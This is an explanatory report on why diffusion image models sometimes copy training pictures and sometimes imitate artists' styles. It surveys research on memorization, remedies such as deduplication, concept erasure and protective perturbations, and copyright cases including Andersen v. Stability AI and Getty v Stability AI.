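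Suppose there are 50,000 training pictures. In a region where one picture in 1,000 falls, a training picture has about 50 neighbours, and the model can produce new pictures in between them. If only one picture in 10 million falls in a region, the expected number of neighbours is 0.005. A training picture there is almost certainly alone, so anything the model generates in that region can be based only on that picture.

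Merger and Goldt trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and found that the models mostly copied pictures that resembled few others. As they added training pictures, copying declined first among pictures that had many similar ones in the set. The models copied trucks and cars more than aeroplanes and ships, probably because photographs of aeroplanes and ships tend to share a blue background. In a collection of celebrity portraits, those of people wearing hats varied more than those of people without hats, and the models copied them more.

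Isolation from other training pictures is evidently not enough to make a much larger model copy a picture. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 unusual training pictures that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested. Merger and Goldt's theory also assumes that the training pictures are independent of one another, which rules out repeats. A hundred copies of one painting would all count as close neighbours, but they would have no variation for the model to learn from.

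The theory implies that Picasso's paintings should be easier to copy than Antoine Blanchard's Paris streets, because Picasso's works differ more from one another and so each has fewer close neighbours. Picasso's style also carried over to new subjects better than Blanchard's. If both patterns hold, variety in an artist's work makes both the style easier to imitate and the individual paintings easier to copy.

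### Longer training and stronger guidance

Copying takes time to develop. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. (This test would fail on data with repeats, because the second nearest picture might be another copy of the first.)

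The networks began producing good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many pictures they had. Copies appeared only after roughly

300 × number of training pictures

steps. With 1,000 pictures, that leaves a stretch from 100,000 to 300,000 steps in which the network makes good faces and no copies. With 10,000 pictures, the stretch lasts until 3 million steps. Doubling the network's width roughly halved both times.

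Bonnaire's team found that larger collections delay copying in proportion to their size even when training uses every picture at every step, so the delay does not arise only because each picture comes up less often. The team attributes it to networks tending to learn smooth functions first, while the perfect denoiser changes abruptly at low noise. In the one-pixel example, the slope of the estimate halfway between black and white is 1/σ², which is 0.25 at σ = 2 but 25 at σ = 0.2. With more training pictures, the network has more of these abrupt changes to learn.

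The exact numbers don't apply to Stable Diffusion, which differs in size, data and training method and uses captions. It is more likely that Stable Diffusion learns in the same order, with general patterns first and individual pictures later. That order would explain why a model whose training stops early enough can draw new faces, and presumably new pictures in Van Gogh's style, without being able to reproduce many of its training pictures.

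A network that is small compared with its training set may never be able to copy all of it. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to use limited capacity: storing as many training pictures as will fit, or learning the general pattern behind them. The researchers calculated the training error of each on artificial data. Trained models switched to copying close to the model size at which storing pictures began to give the lower error.

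Stable Diffusion 1.4 has too few weights to store its whole training set. If the same trade-off applies to single pictures, the model should store the few that let it reduce its total error most. Storing a picture that appears 1,000 times during training would reduce that error far more than storing one that appears once.

Copying also depends on which network is used at medium noise levels. Dodson and colleagues trained one network on 1,000 small photographs and another on 50,000. The first produced copies 92.2% of the time and the second never did. They then swapped the networks for part of the generation process. Using the second network at medium noise and the first elsewhere reduced the copying rate from 92.2% to zero, while the opposite swap raised it from zero to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise had almost no effect. In the one-pixel run, the perfect denoiser also starts to favour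 white at a medium noise level, σ = 0.5.

Strong guidance can push generation towards a copy from the first step. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, show this mathematically for a picture that the model has learned very well. At the start, the estimate without the prompt is close to the average of all the training pictures, and the estimate with the prompt is already close to the memorized one. With a guidance scale of s,

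guided estimate ≈ average + s × (memorized picture − average)

In the one-pixel example, the average is 0. If the prompt belongs to the white picture and s is 7.5, the guided estimate is 7.5, far beyond white. The next noisy pixel therefore moves strongly towards white, and the estimate without the prompt then starts to shift towards white too. If both estimates end up at white, guidance has no difference left to exaggerate, and the output is white.

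Kim and colleagues assume that both estimates are perfect, and their proof doesn't show how many copies guidance causes in a real model. The formula also isn't specific to copying. For the sleeping dog, guidance would exaggerate whatever distinguishes pictures that fit the prompt from the average picture, so turning it up should strengthen Van Gogh's style as well.

### A gradual drift towards the training pictures

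A model's outputs can become more like its training pictures long before any output is a copy. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces and had them generate pictures from the same starting noise. At first, training made the networks' faces more alike. When they were most alike, two networks with no training pictures in common produced nearly identical faces, which must have come from features common to both sets.

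After that, the faces began to differ, and some took on features of the closest faces in their models' training sets. The error on new pictures was still falling, which developers usually take as a sign that a model is still learning general patterns. Fewer than 0.1% of the outputs counted as copies at any point under the test that Bonnaire's team used.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain the drift by the order in which networks learn features. Networks first learn coarse features, which are much the same whichever pictures are in the training set, and later learn finer features, which depend more on the particular pictures. The team confirmed this with artificial data, for which they could calculate the correct answer exactly.

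Kaiser and Kollmann found a similar drift in larger networks that generate photographs of many kinds of objects. They compared the networks' estimates partway through generation with the 20 most similar training pictures and the 20 most similar pictures held back from training. With longer training and larger networks, the estimates moved closer to both groups, but the training pictures were closer by a growing margin. A model can therefore get better at making realistic new pictures while becoming more dependent on its training pictures.

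Whether a model appears to have memorized a picture also depends on how thoroughly it is tested. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that estimated the imitation threshold) repeatedly added noise to a generated picture and removed it again. At one stage of training on small pictures of faces, only 0.1% of a model's ordinary outputs were copies, but after 500 rounds of adding and removing noise, more than 30% were. The model already had a pull towards individual training pictures, but it was too weak or too narrow to show up in normal use.

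None of these experiments involved artists, but a similar drift in art would make style imitation harder to distinguish from partial copying. A model might learn an artist's colours from hundreds of works but learn the exact shape of a forked branch from only two or three. Researchers could test this with the method of Garnier-Brun's team. They would divide an illustrator's pictures into two halves, fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each half, and ask both copies for a tractor from the same starting noise. Anything the two tractors share that the original model would not have drawn must come from features common to both halves. A detail in only one tractor may come from a particular picture.

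## Do remedies for copied pictures also stop style imitation?

As far as the evidence goes, remedies for copied pictures mostly don't stop style imitation. Removing repeated pictures from the training data and adjusting the prompt's influence during generation both reduce copying, but neither is designed to remove an artist's style. Removing a style takes a different remedy, such as concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that an artist's name no longer has its usual effect. But erasure can make the model worse at imitating other artists, and erased styles can come back. Few studies measured both copying and style, so this answer is partly inference.

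### Changing the training data

Before training, a deduplication program computes an embedding for every picture, groups the pictures whose embeddings are nearly identical, and keeps one from each group. If 1,000 copies of a poster are reduced to one, the model trains on the poster once per pass through the data instead of 1,000 times.

The clearest evidence that deduplication reduces copying comes from Stable Diffusion 3's developers, whose small test models produced a fifth as many probable copies when trained on deduplicated data. A filter that treated less similar images as duplicates would catch more template copies, but it would start to delete separate works that look alike, such as Monet's many paintings of one pond.

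For a famous artist, deduplication should leave more than enough pictures for a model to learn the style. If it reduced Van Gogh's 213,000 pictures to one for each of 1,500 works, the remaining 1,500 would still be about five times the estimated imitation threshold for modern artists in Stable Diffusion 2.1. An illustrator whose 300 pictures online show only 60 works, each posted five times, would be left with 60. Deduplication might weaken the model's imitation of her, although the threshold is only a rough guide.

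No one seems to have trained the same model with and without deduplication and compared how well it imitates artists. The closest evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. In the Van Gogh test, it produced few near-copies but consistently showed his style. So style can survive deduplication, though it may get weaker.

Developers can also vary the captions, so that no single phrase always goes with one picture. Chen and colleagues, who measured the 7.4% copy rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1, used a program that finds objects in each training picture and adds their names and rough positions to the caption. Each time the picture comes up in training, one of the resulting captions is picked at random, favouring those that CLIP rates as a good match.

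The copy rate with this method was 2.6%, but the pictures matched their prompts less well. The rate counts both style copies and near-duplicates, so it doesn't show which became rarer. Even a drop in style copies would be weak evidence that the model imitates artists' styles less, because the detector compares each output with one picture at a time.

### Changing the prompt's influence during generation

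Other remedies act while the model generates a picture, without changing the model or its training data. Many of them check for unusually strong guidance, which tends to occur when a prompt triggers a copy because the noise estimates with and without the prompt are far apart.

Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, add a second sign. They found that at low noise levels, the guidance for a memorized prompt tends to point in the same direction as the model's estimate without the prompt. Their score is a weighted sum:

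risk score = a × size of the guidance at high noise + b × cosine similarity between the guidance and the estimate without the prompt at low noise

The program computes both parts from pure noise, before generating anything, which makes detection at least about five times as fast as the previous best method. It then adjusts risky prompts to lower the score.

A remedy for copying may need to act before the picture takes shape. In *Steering Away from Memorization*, Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned guidance off after the first two of 50 steps for one memorized caption, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 still reproduced the training picture. They therefore trained a small controller to act from the start. The prompt reaches the denoiser as 59,136 numbers (77 lists of 768), which a compression network reduces to 64. At each step, the controller slightly adjusts the 64 numbers based on the half-finished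 picture, and the compression network expands them again for the denoiser.

The controller learned by trial and error. It earned a reward when the finished picture matched the prompt, as measured by CLIP, and had to keep the predicted strength of the guidance in the remaining steps within limits. The team tested the method on prompts that Webster had found to trigger copies and compared it with four earlier remedies.

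| Remedy | Average SSCD similarity to the training picture | CLIP similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.313 |
| Adjusting the prompt until guidance weakens | 0.419 | 0.306 |
| Switching off neurons linked to copying | 0.415 | 0.312 |
| Changing attention to parts of the prompt | 0.378 | 0.294 |
| Learned controller | 0.230 | 0.291 |
| Holding back guidance at first | 0.182 | 0.227 |

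The controller had an advantage here because, unlike the other methods, it had trained on 430 of these prompts. But it also did best on 3,000 prompts from another collection, where it lowered the average similarity from 0.503 to 0.145, compared with 0.178 for the next best method. The match with the prompt fell more than in the earlier test, from 0.301 to 0.254, and the team acknowledge that the controller sometimes changes a picture's subject.

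Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, adjust cross-attention in two ways. In the first few steps, they spread the attention given to each word over the neighbouring words. Throughout generation, they also double the weight of the prompt's own words and use only a tenth of the usual weight for the padding that Kim and No linked to copying.

Doubling the words' weight does not restore the copy, because the attention is still spread over neighbouring words. Suppose one word in the middle of a long prompt has all the attention, a weight of 1. With the narrowest spread that the team analyse, the word keeps about 0.40 and its neighbours share the other 0.60. Doubling raises these weights to about 0.80 and 1.20. The prompt as a whole then counts for twice as much, but the word that may have triggered the copy still counts for less than it did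 before the spreading.

With a wider spread, the method lowered the average SSCD similarity from 0.547 to 0.209, but it also lowered the CLIP match with the prompt from 0.303 to 0.269. The same settings also reduced copying on DeepFloyd IF, a diffusion model with a different text encoder. Among 144 pictures from prompts known to trigger template copies, the number of copies fell from 56 to 29.

### What happens to style under these remedies

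Neither Karnik's team nor Joo's measured artists' styles, so the claim that their remedies leave style intact is an inference from how the remedies work. A copy depends on a strong tie between one prompt and one picture. If a remedy weakens that tie, the model relies more on what it learned from the many other pictures that fit the prompt. For the sleeping dog, these include hundreds of different Van Gogh paintings, which all steer the output towards his colours and brushwork.

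Joo's team also tried applying the remedy only to prompts that a detector flagged as risky. Every other prompt produces exactly the same picture as it would without the remedy, so no measurement is needed to show that its style is unchanged. Protection was weaker, with average similarity on memorized prompts falling only to 0.348, because the detector missed some of them.

For the prompts that do get treated, a remedy could strengthen or weaken the requested style. Doubling the weight of every word also doubles the weight of an artist's name, but a remedy that weakens strong guidance might weaken a name that has a strong effect on the picture. Karnik's team found that, with the remedy that holds guidance back, pictures made from the same starting noise began to look alike whatever the prompt. Their average similarity across prompts rose from 0.096 to 0.272, so a requested style could easily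 get lost. Comparing CSD scores for "a dog by Vincent van Gogh" with and without each remedy would be an easy way to test the effect on style.

### Erasing a style

Two teams introduced concept erasure for diffusion models in March 2023. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start with two copies of the model. One stays as it is, and the training program changes the other until its estimate for the prompt "Van Gogh" equals

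original estimate without the prompt − η × (original estimate with the prompt − original estimate without the prompt)

This is the guidance formula with a negative guidance scale. Suppose that at one position the original model estimates 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With η = 1, the edited model learns to output −0.1, which is 0.3 below 0.2 instead of 0.3 above it. The method needs only the artist's name and no paintings, because the original model supplies everything else.

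The effect depends heavily on which weights the program changes. If it changes only the cross-attention weights, which connect the prompt to the picture, the style disappears mainly when the prompt names Van Gogh. If it changes the other weights, other artists' pictures lose some of the features they share with his. The team therefore recommends changing only the cross-attention weights to remove a style. With this method, the model may well keep the ability to produce the style and lose only its link to the name.

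*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested its method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the styles of four contemporary artists and the Japanese series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen participants saw five real works and one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it.

| Further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
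| Stable Diffusion's imitation | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation with the artist's name as a "negative prompt" | 2.22 |
| Imitation with guidance away from the style | 2.00 |
| Imitation after erasure | 1.12 |

The rating after erasure is far below the rating for similar human artists. A model never trained on Kelly McKernan's work might still produce pictures in a similar style, but hardly anyone would attribute the erased model's pictures to her. That fits the method, which pushes the picture away from the style instead of back to neutral.

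Gandikota's team saw no direct copies of these artists' works, so the ratings concern only style. They say they could not use existing methods for making a model forget training data, because those methods assume that someone can list the pictures to forget, and a model may have learned a style from a large and unknown part of its data.

### One method for a style and a picture

The other team used one method on both problems, which makes their study the most direct comparison available. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace whatever they want to erase with something more general. To erase Van Gogh's style, the training program minimises

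loss = ‖estimate for "olive trees, in the style of Van Gogh" − estimate for "olive trees"‖

in simplified form, where the second prompt stands for an ordinary painting of olive trees. It holds the second estimate fixed and changes the first. After about five minutes of training, the model responds to both prompts with an ordinary painting.

To erase a memorized picture, the team used the same formula with different prompts. The first prompt was the caption that triggered the copy, and the second was a paraphrase that asked for the same content. Many paraphrases also triggered the copy, so the team added the three that did so most often to the prompts to be erased. They kept the ten that did so least often as second prompts and filtered out any copies those ten still produced.

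"Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" tested the same kind of model editing on memorized pictures and on styles. For eight memorized pictures, the average share of outputs scoring at least 0.5 on SSCD, a similarity measure used to detect copies, fell from 60.1% to 0.3% after editing. The share fell from 56.5% to 1.5% for the caption "VAN GOGH CAFE TERASSE copy.jpg" and from 26.5% to 0% for Ann Graham Lotz's portrait. The paper also erased the styles of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Monet and Greg Rutkowski, both separately and all from one model. The edited models produced much the same content without the distinctive style.

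However, after the team erased Van Gogh's style, the model could still produce *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title, so they had to erase the title separately. The title and the artist's name evidently work independently in the model, and erasing one can leave the other effective. A variant of the loss, which trains on pictures of the unwanted concept, could remove famous paintings along with the style.

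Conversely, erasing the café picture presumably leaves the style intact. The method replaces it with other pictures of the same content, some of which may be in Van Gogh's style, and the loss does not penalise that. This is again an inference from the method. A direct test would be to erase the café picture and then prompt the model for the sleeping dog.

### Damage to other artists' styles

Kumari's team noticed that erasing Van Gogh sometimes made imitations of Monet worse. Later studies put numbers on such side effects. *GRACE* (2026) applies the method from Gandikota's team to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reports CLIP similarities between pictures and prompts, multiplied by 100:

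| Prompt | Before | After erasing Van Gogh | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 28.38 | 21.88 | 6.50 |
| Monet | 28.52 | 25.54 | 2.98 |
| Picasso | 28.79 | 26.16 | 2.63 |
| Rembrandt | 28.75 | 26.72 | 2.03 |
| General prompts | 26.73 | 26.43 | 0.30 |

The CLIP score for Monet drops almost half as much as the score for Van Gogh, while scores for general prompts hardly change. A developer who tested only general prompts would conclude that the erasure had no side effects. CLIP is a crude measure of style, so these drops can't be read as the share of a style lost, but the gap between the painters and the general prompts is too large to ignore.

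Gandikota's team reported that erasing one artist's style interfered little with other artists' styles. Their participants rated imitations of the artists who had not been erased as more convincing with erasure than with two simpler methods, but both of those also interfere with other styles. *ForceForget* (2026) shows examples in which four methods, including those from Gandikota's and Kumari's teams, weaken Picasso's style when the target is Van Gogh. According to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), this happens because the styles share features inside the model, so removing one artist's features removes part of another's.

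Erasing an artist's style from a model can also damage other concepts, and it is hard to predict which ones. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* compares each model's pictures before and after erasure, using CSD and Gram matrices. Erasing an object mainly harmed similar objects. Erasing an artist's style caused more scattered harm, and the worst-affected concepts were less often closely related to the target. Checking only a handful of Post-Impressionists after erasing Van Gogh would therefore miss some of the damage.

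Newer methods do less damage to other artists' styles. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures this damage with FID, a distance between two sets of pictures that is 0 when their overall statistics match. When the paper's method erased Van Gogh, the FID was 2.44 for Monet's style, 4.80 for Caravaggio's, 5.86 for Picasso's and 8.59 for Andy Warhol's. Using a negative prompt, which tells the model to avoid an artist, pushed the FID above 90 for some other artists. Each of these papers promotes its own method, and the comparisons tend to favour it.

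Tests now cover many artists at once. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) follows an earlier benchmark in erasing 100 artists from a model and checking whether it can still imitate 100 others. This test is closer to what a company would face if artists could demand removal, since small side effects might add up over hundreds of requests. But it also relies on CLIP to judge style.

### How long erasure lasts

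Gandikota's team presented erasure as permanent because it changes the model's weights, so users can't switch it off like a filter. But Kumari's team warned that anyone with full access to the weights could restore an erased concept.

*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) finds that erased concepts can return when someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. The paper proposes erasing concepts without changing the parts of the attention layers that stay stable during typical fine-tuning. This reduced recovery in a range of fine-tuning settings, but the paper does not claim that the erasure is permanent.

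Even perfect erasure could not stop someone from fine-tuning the model to imitate the style again. The model trained almost entirely on photographs needed only 9 to 50 paintings per artist, so a model with one artist erased should not need more. Erasure is most useful for a company that keeps its weights private and controls what users can do with the model. If anyone can download and fine-tune the model, erasure mainly prevents imitation by people who only type the artist's name in a prompt.

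### What artists can do to their own pictures

Artists can alter their pictures before publishing them, although they can't erase anything from a company's model. Glaze, a tool that Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes changes that people barely notice but that cause a model to associate the picture with a different style. The changes only affect models that train on the altered picture and, as Gandikota's team point out, can't remove a style that a model has already learned.

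Tools of this kind usually apply one method at one strength to every picture. Kang and colleagues tested whether that protects all artists equally. They used 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, and tested six protection methods at nine strengths. The weakest setting can change each colour value by at most 2 out of 255, and the strongest by at most 18. For each combination, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a single protected artwork and measured how much of the style the model reproduced.

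Protection varied much more between artworks than between repeated runs on the same artwork. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others. At a fixed average level of visible change, the usual approach missed the CSD threshold set by the team's raters for 17.8% of all artworks, but for 48.4% of the hardest quarter. A tool's average success rate may therefore be a very poor guide to how well it protects a particular picture.

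The researchers' own tool, PATINA, applies a short trial protection, predicts how well each of the 54 combinations would work, and picks the weakest one that should be enough. If it predicts that none will be enough, it warns the artist. At the same average visibility, failures fell to 3.8% overall and 3.0% in the hardest quarter. In a probably more realistic test, where an imitator fine-tuned on four or five works by one artist, failures fell only from 25.4% to 14.8%.

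Those figures apply to favourable conditions. Robert Hönig and colleagues showed that such protection is unreliable in their 2025 paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. Kang's team leave open whether their results hold for protection designed for newer models such as FLUX. They measured style and picture quality, so their study doesn't show whether protected pictures are harder to copy.

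### Opt-outs and rules about names

Kumari's team wrote that every creator should be able to opt out of large models at any time, and offered erasure as a step towards that. In practice, opt-outs have mostly applied to future training. In late 2022, Stability AI agreed to exclude pictures that artists had registered with the start-up Spawning from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. In 2023, OpenAI introduced an opt-out for its future image models.

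An opt-out that covers every copy of a picture, including reposts and shop listings, can prevent a new model from reproducing it exactly. Stopping style imitation is harder, because enough of the artist's other pictures must also be removed. If an illustrator has 400 pictures online and opts out the 150 on her own website, 250 remain, which is still within the rough range of 200 to 330 that early versions of Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a style. A model might also learn some of the same features from other people's imitations of her work.

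Companies can act faster by refusing prompts. When OpenAI launched the diffusion model DALL-E 3 in 2023, it announced that the model would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. Rules based on names proved weak in March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days, users were sharing many family photographs and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded.

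OpenAI wrote in its documentation that the new generator refuses requests that name a living artist's style. It told reporters that this still applied to individual artists but that it permitted "broader studio styles". Hayao Miyazaki was alive and is closely identified with Studio Ghibli's look, so a user could get much the same result by naming the studio instead of him. The episode is evidence about the rule but not about diffusion models, because OpenAI describes this generator as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it.

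Refusing a prompt doesn't change what the model can generate. Frochte's test with Frans Hals suggests that a description of a painting can sometimes replace the artist's name. A filter that checks only for artists' names would miss such descriptions, as well as prompts that give only a painting's title, which is often the most direct way to get a copy.

| Remedy | Exact copies | Style imitation |
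|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Probable copies fell to a fifth in small test models | No controlled measurement; Van Gogh's style still appears in Stable Diffusion 2 |
| Varied captions in training | Less copying | Not measured separately |
| Changes during generation | Average SSCD fell from 0.636 to 0.230 with one method and from 0.547 to 0.209 with another | Not measured; probably survives in most cases |
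| Erasing a memorized picture | Copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3% of outputs | Not measured; the method doesn't target it |
| Erasing a style | A famous painting can survive under its title | Similarity rating fell from 3.21 to 1.12; other styles suffer, and the style can return |
| Protective changes to pictures | Not measured | Can disrupt fine-tuning, but unevenly and unreliably |
| Opt-outs | Should work for future models if they cover every copy | Should work only if too few of the artist's pictures remain |
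| Refusing artists' names | Misses prompts that use only a title | Blocks the name but leaves the ability |

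## Does it matter to artists and courts which of the two a model has copied?

The difference between copying a style and copying an image matters most when an artist sues over what a model produces. A near-duplicate of a copyrighted picture can infringe its copyright, while a new picture in the same style usually doesn't. The difference matters less when the lawsuit is about training, because a developer has to copy whole pictures to train a model, whatever the model learns from them. Outside court, style imitation is probably the bigger worry for most working artists, but the evidence that it has cost them money is indirect.

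### What each kind of output can cost someone

A near-duplicate can replace the original, so someone who has generated a close copy of a stock photograph has no reason to pay the photographer. Known copies are rare, though, and nobody seems to have traced a lost sale to one.

Copies can also harm the person in the picture, who usually doesn't own the copyright. More than half of the pictures that Nasr's team recovered from Stable Diffusion were photographs of recognisable people. Training data can include very private photographs. In 2022, Ars Technica reported that an artist known as Lapine had found photographs from her medical file in LAION. Her discovery shows that such pictures were available for training, not that a model reproduced them. Stable Diffusion 1.4, at least, is unlikely to copy a private photograph that appears only once in its training data.

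Artists worry that imitations of their style will compete with their own work. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2022 that users had typed the artist Greg Rutkowski's name into about 93,000 prompts. He feared that people searching for his paintings would soon find mostly imitations.

Some evidence suggests that image generators have reduced demand for illustration in general. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) that after image generators appeared, advertisements for image-creation work on a large freelancing website fell by 17% relative to advertisements for work that AI could not easily do. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' and illustrators' union, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though people who had lost work may have been keener to answer.

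Neither figure isolates the effect of style imitation. A publisher who wants a polished dragon for a book cover may not care whose style it is in, so Rutkowski could lose the job even to a model that had never learned his style. A better study would compare the incomes of artists a model imitates well with those of similar artists it imitates badly, before and after the model's release.

### What copyright protects

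Copyright protects the particular expression in a work but not the ideas or methods behind it. A federal court in Illinois explained how this applies to style in *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972). The court wrote that Picasso could own the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could paint three women in a Cubist style without infringing it, as long as they didn't substantially copy his portrait.

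To win a US infringement case over a picture, the copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied it and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression. Two people who independently photograph the same lighthouse don't infringe each other's copyright, however similar their photographs are.

Courts judge similarity in two ways, which Moayeri and colleagues call analytic and holistic. In an analytic comparison, the court breaks each picture into its elements and sets aside those anyone may use, such as a sunset or a Cubist face. In a holistic comparison, it considers the overall look and feel. The team designed TagMatch to parallel the analytic comparison and DeepMatch the holistic one.

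Courts can still consider style when they compare two works. In 1987, a New York court found that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan. The judge called style one ingredient of expression and gave weight to the stylistic resemblance. But the poster also repeated details of Steinberg's buildings, and his case would have been much weaker without them.

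Van Gogh is a misleading example here because his copyrights expired long ago, so even a perfect copy of *Starry Night* would not infringe. The legal question arises only for artists who are alive or died fairly recently.

### The argument over protecting style

The legal scholar Oren Bracha argued in 2023 that style lies wholly outside copyright, which applies only to the copying of individual works. Benjamin Sobel disagreed in 2024, describing style as "a constellation of expressive choices" and arguing that the combination may deserve protection even if no single choice would.

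Copyright protection for characters is a precedent for Sobel's side. Moayeri's team point out that US courts have protected James Bond and the Batmobile, which their creators developed over many works. So copyright can sometimes protect something that recurs across works, even when it appears in a new scene.

The comparison is limited, however, because a court can check whether the Batmobile appears in a picture, whereas a style can be applied to any subject. A right in a style could therefore cover pictures of things the artist never drew. It would also restrict other artists who work in a similar style. Jamie Wyeth paints very much like his father, Andrew, and Claude Monet could have had a claim against Alfred Sisley. Sobel himself acknowledges that courts already struggle to analyse a picture's elements while also judging it as a whole, and they would have to do this for an artist's entire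 career.

DeepMatch recognised about nine in ten artists from their real works, which supports one premise of Sobel's argument, that most established artists have a distinctive style. This result doesn't show how closely another artist may imitate that style.

In 2023 Adobe, which makes Photoshop, proposed a way around this problem. Its Federal Anti-Impersonation Right would let artists sue people who deliberately use AI to imitate their style for commercial gain. Courts would then spend less time deciding where a style begins and ends, and more on what the user intended. The proposal suits Adobe, which sells its own image generator, because it puts liability mainly on people who misuse such tools.

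The proposal does not appear to have become law. In a 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a new federal right against fake versions of people's voices and likenesses, but advised Congress not to extend it to artistic style for now.

### Lawsuits over outputs

In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. The artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The "For Now" suggests that the dismissal may not be final, but it illustrates that a claim about AI outputs has to pass the same similarity test as any other claim of copying.

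The best-known artists' lawsuit faced the same problem. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023. They alleged that every picture from Stable Diffusion was an infringing derivative work, meaning an unauthorised adaptation of the training pictures. But they also conceded that no output was likely to closely match any particular training picture, according to Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*.

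Judge William Orrick rejected the claim about every output in October 2023. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit*, he found it implausible that all the training pictures were copyrighted, or that every output relied on copyrighted ones. The artists would have to point to specific outputs that resembled specific works, and their own concession made that difficult. Baker Botts' *New Court Orders Reshape AI Copyright Issues* quotes the order's requirement that a derivative work "still bear some similarity to the original work" or contain its protected elements.

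The concession fairly describes most of what Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces, but it leaves out the small share of outputs that are copies, which are the ones that could pass the test.

A newer case may depend on whether photographs have a style. EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in July 2026. EVOX says that about 104,000 of its photographs were in the LAION data used to train Stable Diffusion. In October, three of the defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), they argue in part that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has set a hearing for 11 January 2027 and has not ruled.

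If the outputs share only those features with EVOX's pictures, the defendants have a strong argument, since other car photographers use the same features. But Stable Diffusion's most common partial copies are of product photographs, and at first glance these copies can also seem to share only a format. Comparing outputs with individual photographs can separate the two cases, because a shared style would be a hard way to explain reflections that fall in the same places on the same car.

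Disney, Universal and Warner Bros are suing Midjourney over pictures of characters including Yoda, Bugs Bunny and Superman. A picture of Yoda riding a bicycle might not closely match any training picture, and a copy detector such as SSCD would probably pass it as new. It could still infringe copyright because the character is protected, so a low copying score doesn't rule out infringement. The case was still far from a decision in July 2026. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the two sides were then arguing over whether the studios had to reveal their own use of AI.

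### Lawsuits over the model itself

If a model contains copies of protected pictures, distributing it might infringe copyright even if nobody ever uses it to generate a copy. A London court ruled on a version of this claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025.

By then, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training took place in Britain. It had also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question, so the English court never ruled on near-duplicate outputs. The judge, Joanna Smith, later insisted that the court's order record how Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could suggest she had decided them.

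Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". Under the statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered the model's weights because making them involved copying Getty's pictures. It did not claim that the weights contained any of the pictures.

Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains the judge's reasoning. She accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an "article", but ruled that an article must be a copy to be an infringing copy. She relied on the earlier case *Sony v Ball*, in which an article stopped being an infringing copy once it no longer contained the copied work. Because the weights had never contained a copied work, she concluded that they were not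 an infringing copy.

Expert evidence supported the judge. The LAION collection takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. The weights could still store a few pictures, but Getty didn't argue that they stored any of its own. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a post on the technology law blog TechnoLlama, quotes the judge's finding that there was "no evidence of any Copyright Work having been 'memorized' by the Model". The post concludes that copyright owners must show that a model has memorized their particular work, and that memorization will matter mainly if the model can output the work.

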